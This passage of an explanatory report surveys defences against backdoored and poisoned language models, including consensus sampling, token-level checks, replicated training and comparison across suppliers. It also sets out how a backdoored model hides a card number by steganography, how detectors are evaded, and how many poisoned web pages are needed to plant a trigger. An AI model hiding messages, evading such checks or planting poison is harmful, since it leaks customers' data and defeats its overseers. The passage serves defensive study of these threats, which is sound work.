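The risk bound would hold even if the system abstained on every prompt. How often it abstains depends on the models' overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible texts, of the lower of the two probabilities they give each text. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never write the same text have an overlap of 0.

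The most a backdoored model can do to force abstention is to give every sensible text a probability of zero. With three models, the two smallest probabilities are then zero and the lower of the two clean ones, so a round still produces an output with probability equal to half the overlap between the clean models. In general, if Δ is the overlap among the safe models,

chance of abstaining ≤ (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ

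With an overlap of 0.2 and s = 2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. This limit is 35% after 10 rounds, 10% after 22 and 1% after 44, but the risk bound for 44 rounds is 44 times the bound for one. The limit on abstaining holds only if more than half of the models are safe. Without a safe majority, the risk bound still holds, but the unsafe models can make the system abstain at any time.

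Long texts are the main difficulty, because the overlap between two honest models' output distributions shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. This happens even when the models differ only slightly, for example if one picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time wherever there are two possible wordings.

| Choices of wording in the text | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
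| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 4.4% |
| 400 | 0.005% |

With 400 choices and a hostile third model, the sampler might need about 26,000 rounds to answer half the time.

Real models may differ even more than this. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) compared small models with larger ones from the same family and found an average overlap of about 66% for a single token on ordinary prompts. Two leading models might overlap more, since the small models are much weaker than the larger ones. Kalai and colleagues also expect overlap to shrink more slowly than in the example above, because a good model continuing a text will usually keep to its style, even if the model would otherwise write differently. Still, they report that Vyas, Kakade and Barak, whose 2023 work on copyright inspired theirs, found very little overlap even between language models trained by the same method.

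They suggest several ways to raise the acceptance probability. A small model that the buyer trusts could write the text using short hints from the large models, which would check the result. This moves much of the trust to the small model. Another option is slack, which multiplies the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. The system then abstains far less often, but the leakage bound rises by L bits and the risk bound by a factor of 2ᴸ. Five bits of slack would raise the acceptance probability in the suspicious example above from 0.03 to 0.94. Slack is less dangerous when the hidden message is long. If a letter encodes a 67-bit card number, the clean models will typically give it around 2⁻⁶⁷ times the probability that the backdoored model does, so even 20 bits of slack would almost never let it through.

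### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling without any language models. Two safe sources produced strings of 64 random bits, one with fair coins and the other with coins that came up 1 on 52% of flips. A third source fixed up to 16 bits, in secret positions, to spell out a message. In 20,000 trials per setting, longer messages got through less often and extra rounds reduced abstention. The two safe sources overlap by about 87%, so by the formula the sampler abstains at most 6% of the time after five rounds.

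In the other experiment, Kalai and colleagues gave 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", to Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images from tokens. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model. The third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of that source's images.

| Method | Abstained | Abstention predicted by the formula | Output contained the hidden number |
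|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 0% | 0% | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% (20–56%) | 50% | 0% (0–12%) |
| 2 rounds | 23% (10–42%) | 25% | 0% (0–12%) |
| 3 rounds | 10% (2–27%) | 13% | 0% (0–12%) |
| 4 rounds | 0% (0–12%) | 6% | 0% (0–12%) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The 33% is true by construction, because one source in three was hiding numbers.

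This experiment shows that the method works as designed on real image probabilities, but it did not test models from different suppliers. Both clean sources were the same model, so their overlap was 1, the best possible case. The predictions in the table follow from that overlap. The dishonest source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0. Kalai and colleagues reasonably call the experiment a sanity check.

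### Always giving an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and that colluding models can make harmful answers relatively more likely to pass by giving sensible ones a very low probability. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s candidates that had the highest chance of passing, adds up the k − s largest probabilities for each, and returns the candidate with the highest total.

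With three models and s = 2, this means returning whichever of two shortlisted texts received the highest confidence from a single model. A backdoored model can assign full confidence to its own text, so the defence works only if that text stays off the shortlist.

The risk bound for the new method is the old bound plus the probability that every round fails and the final pick is unsafe. In the proof, this extra term is negligible because it shrinks as the number of rounds, R, grows. But the guarantee also assumes at least as many models as rounds. With three models, three rounds and an overlap of 0.2, all the rounds can fail up to 73% of the time.

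The paper tested both methods in 8,000 simulated runs, with probabilities based on the outputs of Qwen models. The "safe rate", the share of requests that ended with an answer from a safe model, was 83% for Reliable Consensus Sampling and 20% for consensus sampling. This measure counts both abstentions and answers from unsafe models as failures, so it helps to separate the two.

| | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
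|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, safe majority | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Reliable version, safe majority | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, unsafe models collude | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Reliable version, unsafe models collude | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The reliable version delivered an unsafe model's answer about twice as often. If the bank can hand difficult cases to a clerk, it should prefer plain consensus sampling. If it must have an answer every time, the reliable version is better, because a larger share of the answers it gives come from safe models. (An unsafe model's answer may still be harmless, so these figures overstate the danger for both methods.)

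*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also adds a feedback step. When someone finds that an answer was unsafe, the system stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability on similar tasks. This identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the hidden message.

### Checking one model's tokens against another's

Some defences compare two models one token at a time, so the loss of overlap over long texts doesn't matter. In *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a second, reference model checks each token the main model generates. If the main model gives a token at least 20 times the probability that the reference model does, the reference model's choice replaces it.

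Li and colleagues tested CleanGen against five published attacks, which succeeded between 20% and 77% of the time without it and at most 3% of the time with it. On ordinary prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens with the reference model's, answer quality hardly changed, and generation took 1.3 times as long on average. The reference model can be weaker, and can even have a backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it.

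That last condition is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reference model can override the main model. When its own trigger appears, a backdoored reference could give every honest token a tiny probability and then replace it with a different one. Li and colleagues' tests with backdoored references measured whether the main model's backdoor still worked and how helpful the answers were, but did not directly test what the reference does on its own trigger. CleanGen also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which in practice favours two models from one family. Both models in these tests were descendants of Meta's Llama, so a backdoor in Llama itself could have been in both.

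Checking token by token also misses steganography. If a backdoored model encodes one bit by always choosing the first of two equally good wordings, the reference model gives that wording a probability of about 50%, so the ratio between the two models' probabilities is about 2, far below the threshold of 20. After 67 such choices, the text contains the whole card number and no token has exceeded the threshold. Consensus sampling would compare the probabilities of the whole text, which would differ by a factor of 2⁶⁷. CleanGen is therefore suited to attacks that make a model produce text that a clean model would be very unlikely to produce.

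Wen and colleagues get a similar signal with almost no extra computation from speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up large models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. The chance that it accepts a token equals the overlap between the two models' next-token probabilities at that point. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, its predictions diverge from the draft model's. In one test with a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of accepted tokens fell from 66% to 12%. Their detector, SpecGuard, raises an alarm when this share is abnormal but doesn't change the text, so the system needs a fallback for suspicious prompts.

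To catch 95% of triggered prompts in the main tests, the detector raised false alarms on 3% to 10% of ordinary ones. When the backdoor promoted a brand in conversations about technology, the detector ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the draft model had the same trigger and response as the main model, the share of accepted tokens rose instead of falling, so Wen and colleagues recommend an alarm for changes in either direction.

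The paper also claims that an attacker who knows the draft model can't make an attack both strong and hard to detect. But one of the attacks it tested came close, succeeding 92% of the time while the detector's ranking was right only 56% of the time.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, manage without a second supplier. They work with models that write Verilog, a language for describing chips, and compare one model's predictions for two versions of the same request. One is the full request. The other is a summary by a small separate model that keeps only what affects how the chip behaves, such as "8-bit synchronous counter", and drops words like "efficient" or "security", where known attacks hide their triggers. The more the two sets of predictions differ, the more weight the summary gets:

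combined score = summary score + e^(−βD) × (full score − summary score)

Here D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores over the whole vocabulary, and β is a setting, normally 1.5. On three attacks, the success rate fell from about 89% to 2.2% on one benchmark and to 1.4% on the other (other figures in the paper give 2.6%). The share of designs that passed their tests stayed the same or improved.

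Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a trigger can push the combined score, but they assume that D is about as large as the push. If a trigger raised the score of one token by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, D would change so little that the formula would cut the push by only 8%. An attacker could also put the trigger in the part that the summary keeps, such as a request to handle a particular input value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend other checks. The method can limit the damage from one suspect supplier, but it gives no guarantee to a buyer who knows nothing about the trigger.

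### Comparing actions and results instead of text

Often the bank doesn't need free text. If a customer asks to move a payment date, three models can each fill in a form with the type of action, the account number and the new date. The voter compares the fields and acts if at least two forms match. Kalai and colleagues point out that agreement and overlap are the same thing for yes-or-no decisions, and they expect substantial overlap for other tightly specified outputs, such as chemical formulas. They give no measurements, so the bank would need to measure how often its own models agree on its forms.

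The voter should build the command itself from the values that won the vote. If it forwards one model's version of the command, any field that was not compared can carry a hidden message. Ten letters chosen by the model in a reference field can encode 47 bits, and 15 can encode a whole card number. Letters to customers can come from templates filled in with the agreed values.

With code, the bank can compare what programs do instead of how they are written. It asks three models for the same program, runs all three programs on each input and takes a vote on the results. This is the original form of N-version design, and it is subject to the correlated errors that Nogueira and colleagues measured. As with loan decisions, the bank has to keep voting for as long as it uses the programs, not just test them once.

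Comparing outputs also misses anything that doesn't change them. In the attack that Yang and colleagues studied, the model adds two lines to a chip design that copy the chip's input into a hidden register. Because the chip's outputs stay the same, the design passes every test and would agree with the others in any vote. For software, the bank can run each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that lets data out only through the voter, so a hidden copy stays inside. For a chip, somebody with physical access may be able to read the register indirectly, and voting on outputs can't prevent that.

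### Long runs by agents

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps and using tools. Each step is a new prompt, and the bounds for consensus sampling apply to one prompt at a time.

In a run of 1,000 steps, assume an overlap of 0.2 at each step and clean models that do something unsafe once in a million steps. For 90% of runs to finish without abstaining, the chance of abstaining at each step has to be about one in 10,000, which takes 88 rounds per step. The risk for the whole run is then at most 1,000 × 88 × 0.000001, or about 9%. Each step can leak up to 6.5 bits, so the run can leak up to about 6,500 bits, enough for more than 90 card numbers. These are worst cases, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that an attacker who can't see the other models would achieve much less. But the bounds are the reason to use the method, and they become weak over 1,000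 steps.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable. For example, one £50 transfer may be fine, but 1,000 are not. Kalai and colleagues define safety by classifying each output as safe or unsafe, which they say leaves out harm that builds up over several interactions.

Three agents working separately on the same task soon open different files or try different fixes, so by step 10 the voter has no matching actions to compare. One solution is to show all three models the same history and require agreement on every step, but this brings back the accumulating bounds. Another is to let each agent work alone in its own sandbox and compare only the final proposals, such as whether to freeze an account. The backdoored agent then has one chance to influence the outcome instead of 1,000, and the two clean agents never see anything it wrote. This works only if the voter can compare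 the results and the agents can't get anything else out of their sandboxes. Even an online search can leak a customer's data, because an agent can put it in the search terms or the web address.

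## Comparing models from different suppliers to find a backdoor

Voting requires running several suppliers' models for as long as the system is in use. The bank could instead compare the model it intends to use with a second supplier's model once, before deployment. If the comparison exposed a backdoor, the bank could reject the supplier of the backdoored model. It could then run a single model, which would be much cheaper than running three on every application.

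Inspection is harder than voting because no trigger has arrived yet, so the inspector has to find the trigger or some other trace of the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with a signature backdoor, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and its clean original differ. The bank doesn't have the original, and a rival supplier's model wouldn't make triggers easy to find. If it did, the bank could train a similar model itself and find them without the rival, which the proof rules out.

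### Harmless disagreements come first

Models from different suppliers disagree on many inputs even when none has a backdoor. During voting, these disagreements cause false alarms, but an attack would at least be among the flagged inputs. If a bank instead runs invented applications through two models, and one has a signature backdoor, it will find many disagreements, but practically none will involve a trigger, because an invented application almost never contains a valid signature.

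*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scan that looks for anomalies in a language model without comparing it to a reference model. In a small development test, the scan marked all five clean models as "suspicious", some because of anomalies involving special tokens. It labeled none of them backdoored, but a buyer who rejected every suspicious model would have rejected all five. Researchers have therefore tried to make clean models so similar that a backdoored one stands out.

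### Replicating part of the training

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a client who has her own data and training recipe but rents the computing power. She picks one cloud provider to do the whole training run, divides the run into segments, and has other providers repeat some of them. All providers start a segment from the same weights and follow the same instructions, so honest ones should return nearly the same model. A dishonest provider also has to teach its model the backdoor, which should make that model differ from the rest. The method assumes that some providers are honest and that the dishonest ones do not collude or plant identical backdoors.

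The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models. She then finds the tightest group of distances, of the size that the honest pairs should form, and tests whether the distances from the main provider's model to the others fit that group. To measure distance, she hides random parts of some reference images and uses the changes in each model's answers to estimate which parts of an image matter to that model. Comparing the weights directly worked less well, because a dishonest provider can keep its weights close to the starting point by using a low learning rate.

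In the main experiments, eight of 16 providers were dishonest, each using its own variant of one of five published attacks. Over 15 runs, the method judged 239 of 240 providers correctly, a reported accuracy of 99.6%. It caught all 120 dishonest providers and wrongly flagged one honest one. The runs drew on a small set of attacks, though, so this result is much weaker evidence of how the method would perform against a new kind of attack.

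Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and trained their backdoored model to imitate a clean one on partly hidden images. This reduced the distance but never brought it into the range for clean models. Neural Cleanse, a detector that examines a single model, was easier to evade. It missed half of the backdoored models when the provider used a hundredth of the normal learning rate on the poisoned examples.

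The statistical test needs about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time. A bank with only three providers can send each of them the same segment five times and treat the results as 15 separate models, which worked in a test with one dishonest provider. But a dishonest provider can return the same model five times, and identical copies are more similar to each other than honestly trained models are. The method may therefore fail if at least half the models come from dishonest providers.

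Checking every segment would be expensive. If the client checks m segments of k steps each, out of T steps in total, the chance of catching a provider who cheats in a single step is

mk / T

and with n providers the extra cost is mk(n − 1) steps. One of the runs had 45 segments. Checking nine of them with three providers would add 40% to the cost and catch a one-step cheat 20% of the time. If the client misses it, later checks won't help, because every provider then starts from weights that already contain the backdoor and the honest ones simply carry it along.

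### Searching for a trigger that separates two models

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) needs only two providers, who train models on the same data from the same instructions. Either provider may plant a backdoor, but neither knows how the client will check for one. The client adjusts the position and pattern of a patch pasted onto images, searching for a small patch that pushes a model strongly towards one answer and makes the two models' internal activations as dissimilar as possible.

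A well-chosen patch can also fool a clean model, so the client then trains both models a little further on a tenth of the clean data. Planted backdoors tend to fade with this extra training. If the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, she concludes that the model had a backdoor.

On a standard image classifier, the method detected 97.5% to 100% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean ones. On LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, it detected 90% to 95% and wrongly flagged up to 10%, in tests with only ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack. Without the extra training step, the method flagged 10% to 30% of clean models. So even when two providers train on the same data, a search for disagreement between their models often finds a harmless one.

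### Mystery shopping

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer protection authority test a provider by posing as an ordinary customer. The authority would order a model trained on data it has chosen, then compare it with reference models it has trained on its own trusted computers. The reference models take the place of models from other suppliers.

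The backdoors are semantic, meaning the trigger is a kind of natural image with no added pattern. For example, a model might classify pictures of fruit as horses. The authority trains 14 clean models, which differ only in their random numbers, and 14 models that it backdoors itself. It scores a suspect model by its median distance from the clean models and sets the threshold that best separates the clean models from the backdoored ones.

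Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models detected plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1. For one common type of network, J was 0.86 with ordinary training and 1 when the authority ordered adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately altered images.

In a further test, the provider trained its backdoored model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. On a mixture of these disguised models and undisguised ones, J fell to 0.72 even with 180 reference models, which means 43 of 50 verdicts were correct. The best comparison used images generated from the suspect model, chosen because the model confidently put them in a class whose training images looked quite different. For the model that classified fruit as horses, these images looked like fruit.

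The scheme costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse the reference models as long as the task stays secret. It can also flag a provider who was merely careless, for example one who stopped training early. A provider who suspects a test can deliver a clean model, so a passing result is weak evidence that other customers receive clean models.

### Do these methods escape the proofs?

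None of the three groups tested a cryptographic backdoor. Most of their attacks trained a model on poisoned examples, and Kaneko's result suggests that poisoned labels alone can't produce a backdoor with cryptographic hardness. So whether the methods would work on a signature backdoor depends on the premises of the proof.

One premise is that the tester judges the model by its behaviour, as replicated training (with its default distance) and mystery shopping both do. A signature-backdoored model gives the same answers as its clean original on every image the tester can feasibly produce, so it is as close to the honest models as the original would have been, and the provider passes the test.

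*Lie Detector* also examines internal activations, but its verdict depends on finding a working trigger, which the theorem rules out. It looks for a single patch that works on every image, whereas a signature must be computed separately for each image. The extra training would not help either, because most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive it.

The proof does not establish that the signature checker is hidden from someone who reads the weights, so replicated training might still expose it. Because the client fixes the architecture, the provider has to build the checker from the network's existing units instead of attaching a separate circuit. A large network may well have room, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that the checkers for some signature schemes fit into a network four layers deep. But its weights would probably look very different from those the honest providers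 return. The bank should therefore compare weights as well as behaviour, although Jia and colleagues did not test weight comparison against a signature checker.

Forgetting also helps the method somewhat. An ordinary backdoor can fade as training continues, so the provider has to keep reinforcing it and risks being checked each time. But a provider can add a signature backdoor to a finished classifier in a single step, without any training data, and it need not fade. The client then has only the mk/T chance of checking the right segment.

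Backdoors hidden in the random numbers depend on the supplier drawing those numbers, but in replicated training the client can choose the starting weights herself. If the first layer is supposed to stay random and untrained, she can check that it comes back unchanged. She should also fix the order of the training examples, because attackers can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean data.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest another use for several suppliers. A group of servers could generate the random numbers together using a coin-flipping protocol. Each server commits to a string of random bits before seeing the others' strings, and the servers then combine them. The result is random if at least one server chose its string honestly.

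The other two methods let the provider choose the random numbers. In mystery shopping, the clean reference models differ from each other in their random numbers, so a model built from doctored random numbers looks like another clean model.

| Method | What the buyer needs | Does it catch a signature backdoor? | Does it stop a backdoor in the random numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated training | Data, recipe and several providers | Not by behaviour, perhaps by weights | Yes, if she supplies the random numbers |
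| *Lie Detector* | Data, recipe and two providers | No | No |
| Mystery shopping | Data, recipe and trusted computers | No | No |

Researchers are extending undetectable backdoors to larger networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) plants one in two common designs of image classifier and bases its claim of undetectability on the hardness of sparse PCA. Three detectors that examine one model at a time, including Neural Cleanse, could not reliably tell the backdoored models from clean reference models, but the reference models had random noise added to them. A provider required to follow an exact training recipe would have no excuse for that noise, so a client who had the training replicated and compared the weights might notice it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) also cites a construction for certain deep networks that would defeat even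 a tester with unlimited computing power.

### Training alike or training differently

All three methods need models trained in the same way, because the differences between clean models limit what a comparison can detect. Suppose an ordinary backdoor raises a model's rate of disagreement with other models by one percentage point. If clean models trained in the same way disagree with each other on 1.0% to 1.2% of inputs, a model that disagrees on 2% stands out. But clean models from different suppliers might disagree on 4% to 13% of inputs, and nobody would notice an extra point.

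Jia and colleagues saw this happen when they raised the learning rate tenfold. The honest models drifted apart, and the method could no longer pick out the honest group accurately. Khilar had a similar problem when comparing fine-tuned language models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Differences in the training recipe made two of six clean models look backdoored until Khilar rescaled the changes in each model to a common size.

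Voting, by contrast, works better when the models make different mistakes, as Nogueira and colleagues found when they combined programs from different models. Classifiers trained from the same weights on the same data mostly make the same mistakes, so a vote among them corrects few ordinary errors.

A vote among near-copies can still block a backdoor planted by one cloud provider, because the two clean models will usually both refuse the triggered application. But the vote doesn't protect the bank against problems the copies share, such as a poisoned dataset or a flaw in the recipe. Identical training is reasonable if the bank distrusts only the company that runs the computers. If it also distrusts the data or the recipe, it needs models that differ in those respects, and then it can't usefully compare them with each other.

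The bank can train three different models and still check each run by replication if it pays for the extra computation. It could write three recipes and have each provider carry out one. With only three providers, each checked segment has to run 15 times instead of once. Checking a fifth of the segments therefore adds 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 training runs per recipe, so the three models take about 11 training runs instead of three. This only works if the bank knows how to write three good recipes. A bank that hires suppliers for their expertise has no recipe to replicate, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that proofs of correct training have the same problem.

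### When suppliers disclose neither data nor recipe

A buyer of finished models is often in this position, where none of the three methods works as designed. Berta and colleagues say theirs can't test a service built on the provider's private data, because nobody else can train the reference models. How much the buyer can still do depends on what the supplier provides.

If the buyer gets the weights, she or an expert can look for parts of the network that have no obvious purpose, such as a signature checker. If the supplier also names the public base model it started from, she can examine what the supplier changed. Khilar's method does this for language models by measuring how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then comparing the results with those from a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Five clean models are enough, and they don't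 need to have been trained for the same task, so the buyer can make them herself.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest score was part of the trigger phrase. But when Khilar trained models to keep this score low, the method found none of the triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. The main experiments used small models, with well under a billion parameters.

If the supplier also trains models to order, the buyer can place a test order with her own data, preferably through someone the supplier won't recognise. Jia and colleagues suggest such a trial before hiring a supplier, and note that it assumes the supplier stays honest afterwards. The supplier might also plant backdoors only in models for customers worth attacking.

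A buyer who can only send inputs and read the answers can do little more than test the models on cases with known answers. These tests may expose a crude backdoor if she happens to guess the trigger.

She should treat failing any of these tests as a reason to reject a supplier, but passing as only a weak reason to trust one. Suppose 1% of suppliers are compromised, and a test flags 95% of ordinary backdoors and 5% of clean models. If every attacker uses an ordinary backdoor, a supplier who passes has about a 0.05% chance of being compromised. If half of them use a backdoor that the test can't distinguish from honest training, that chance rises to about 0.5%. A supplier who fails is then about 91% likely to be honest. If all of them use such a backdoor, the chance that a supplier is compromised is 1% whatever the test result.

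## Shared training data as a common point of attack

If every supplier's model contains the same backdoor, comparing the models won't expose it and voting won't stop it. The earlier estimate for three suppliers used 0.001 as the probability of a shared cause, but that figure was only an illustration. Public training data is an obvious possible cause, because even unconnected suppliers download many of the same web pages, and strangers can add text to some of them.

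### A nonsense phrase in two companies' models

Something like this has already happened by accident. The AI Incident Database traces the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to a digitisation error that merged unrelated words in scientific texts from the 1950s, and to a later translation error between Farsi and English that put it into papers in 2017 and 2019.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested whether language models would produce the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them excerpts from the original papers to continue. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 and the older model BERT did not produce the phrase, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that the phrase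 first appeared with GPT-3 in 2020, and that the team thinks it probably came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

The same mistaken phrase from the public web ended up in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors. The route through Common Crawl is an inference, because OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data, according to the copy of Snoswell and colleagues' article on Information for Practice. The phrase is not a backdoor, since it needs no trigger, but deliberately poisoned data could reach both companies' models the same way.

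### How much of their data suppliers share

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls Common Crawl a foundation for training most language models. The archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, but it leaves out pages behind a login. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) quotes its main crawl engineer calling it "very, very small" compared with all the addresses on the web. A supplier that ran its own crawler could therefore collect many pages that the archive lacks.

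Developers of open models mostly draw their training data from the same source, Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, and all the documents in the DCLM and FineWeb training sets. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), well-known mixtures such as the Pile, RedPajama and Nemotron-CC also sample Common Crawl and add academic texts, books, code, and medical and legal documents.

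Teams filter the crawl differently but keep much of the same text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured the overlap between public training sets in several languages. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which independent teams built, share 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish. C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion, so the amount of shared text depends on the choice of datasets.

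After pretraining, the long first stage on general text, suppliers fine-tune a model on requests paired with good answers, and they share data at this stage too. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that developers usually rely on a few well-known public datasets, such as Alpaca for general requests and CodeAlpaca for programming. An attacker can guess which ones a developer will use.

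All these figures describe open datasets. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that only a few projects release everything they trained on. A buyer of commercial models therefore usually can't find out how much her suppliers' data overlaps, and she should assume the overlap is large unless a supplier can show otherwise.

Open models, at least, can be trained on separate data. *Common Corpus* (2025) compares its collection with the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb and reports that less than 2% of pages overlap. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a dataset made only of public-domain and openly licensed text, and two models trained on it.

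One supplier with separate training data does not protect a two-out-of-three vote if the other two train on the same poisoned crawl. The bank needs two suppliers with separate data, unless it requires all three models to agree, in which case one is enough.

### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant.

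Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

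The near-constant number of documents needed to poison a model weakens a vote, because documents that poison the smallest model can poison the largest one as well, provided that they survive each supplier's filters. If the number needed grew in proportion to the training data, a supplier with 20 times as much data would be 20 times as hard to poison, and the bank could gain some protection by mixing large and small suppliers.

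Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The same held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

The pretraining result has clear limits. A model with 13 billion parameters is much smaller than a frontier model, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably notes that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product.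 In a further experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

Part of that gap has since closed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. A trigger could then make the agent produce a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the agent did this at least once in 32 tries on 13% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tests.

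So a harmful behaviour can survive clean post-training, and in these tests it survived better in larger models. But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the number in those documents, and the largest model still sometimes produced the command. That model had four billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

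250 is not a safe threshold either. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples fixed, and the attack's success rate still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. Testing a model's resistance with randomly chosen poison can therefore badly underestimate the worst case.

### Whether the poison gets in

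In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale datasets was already practical. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) names their two cheap methods. Split-view poisoning affects datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pages, because the content at an address can change after the dataset's makers have checked it. Frontrunning affects sources such as Wikipedia that dataset makers copy at predictable times, because a malicious edit made just before copying stays in the copy even if an editor soon reverses it on the site.

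Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, and so about 0.27% of Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3. Those figures imply that Wikipedia made up about 4% of Dolma. Graf and colleagues put its share of Dolma 3 at only 0.067%, though they count documents and the older estimate counts tokens. Attacks on Wikipedia alone can therefore reach only a small part of current models' training data.

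Graf and colleagues studied the rest of the web, particularly comments that anyone can post under other people's articles. They replaced existing comments on archived pages with their own text, then put the pages through the same kind of cleaning used to produce Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live sites.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
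| The page passes the rule-based, language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

Across Common Crawl, a rate of 0.13% amounts to more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the final data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, and Graf and colleagues think that automated commenting could make between 100,000 and a million. More attempts may be needed in practice, because many sites moderate comments and their simulation did not fully cover this.

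Using several suppliers adds less to the attacker's work than one might hope, because the same planted pages can count towards more than one supplier. Suppose three suppliers' filters let through 0.13%, 0.05% and 0.01% of planted pages. Reaching the first supplier takes about 190,000 attempts. Reaching the first two, which is enough to win a two-out-of-three vote, takes 500,000 in total. That is about 2.6 times as many attempts, and the attacker never has to approach either company.

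Some of the ways suppliers collect and process web text limit poisoning. Text in automated advertisements, for example, never reaches the training data, because the crawler doesn't capture it. Many developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison that looked like gibberish or repeated instructions, but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

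They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. The models picked up the preference, but fine-tuning on clean data left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the larger ones. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend with size. This may be because clean fine-tuning acts directly on a preference that shows in ordinary answers, while a backdoor with a rare trigger seldom activates during fine-tuning.

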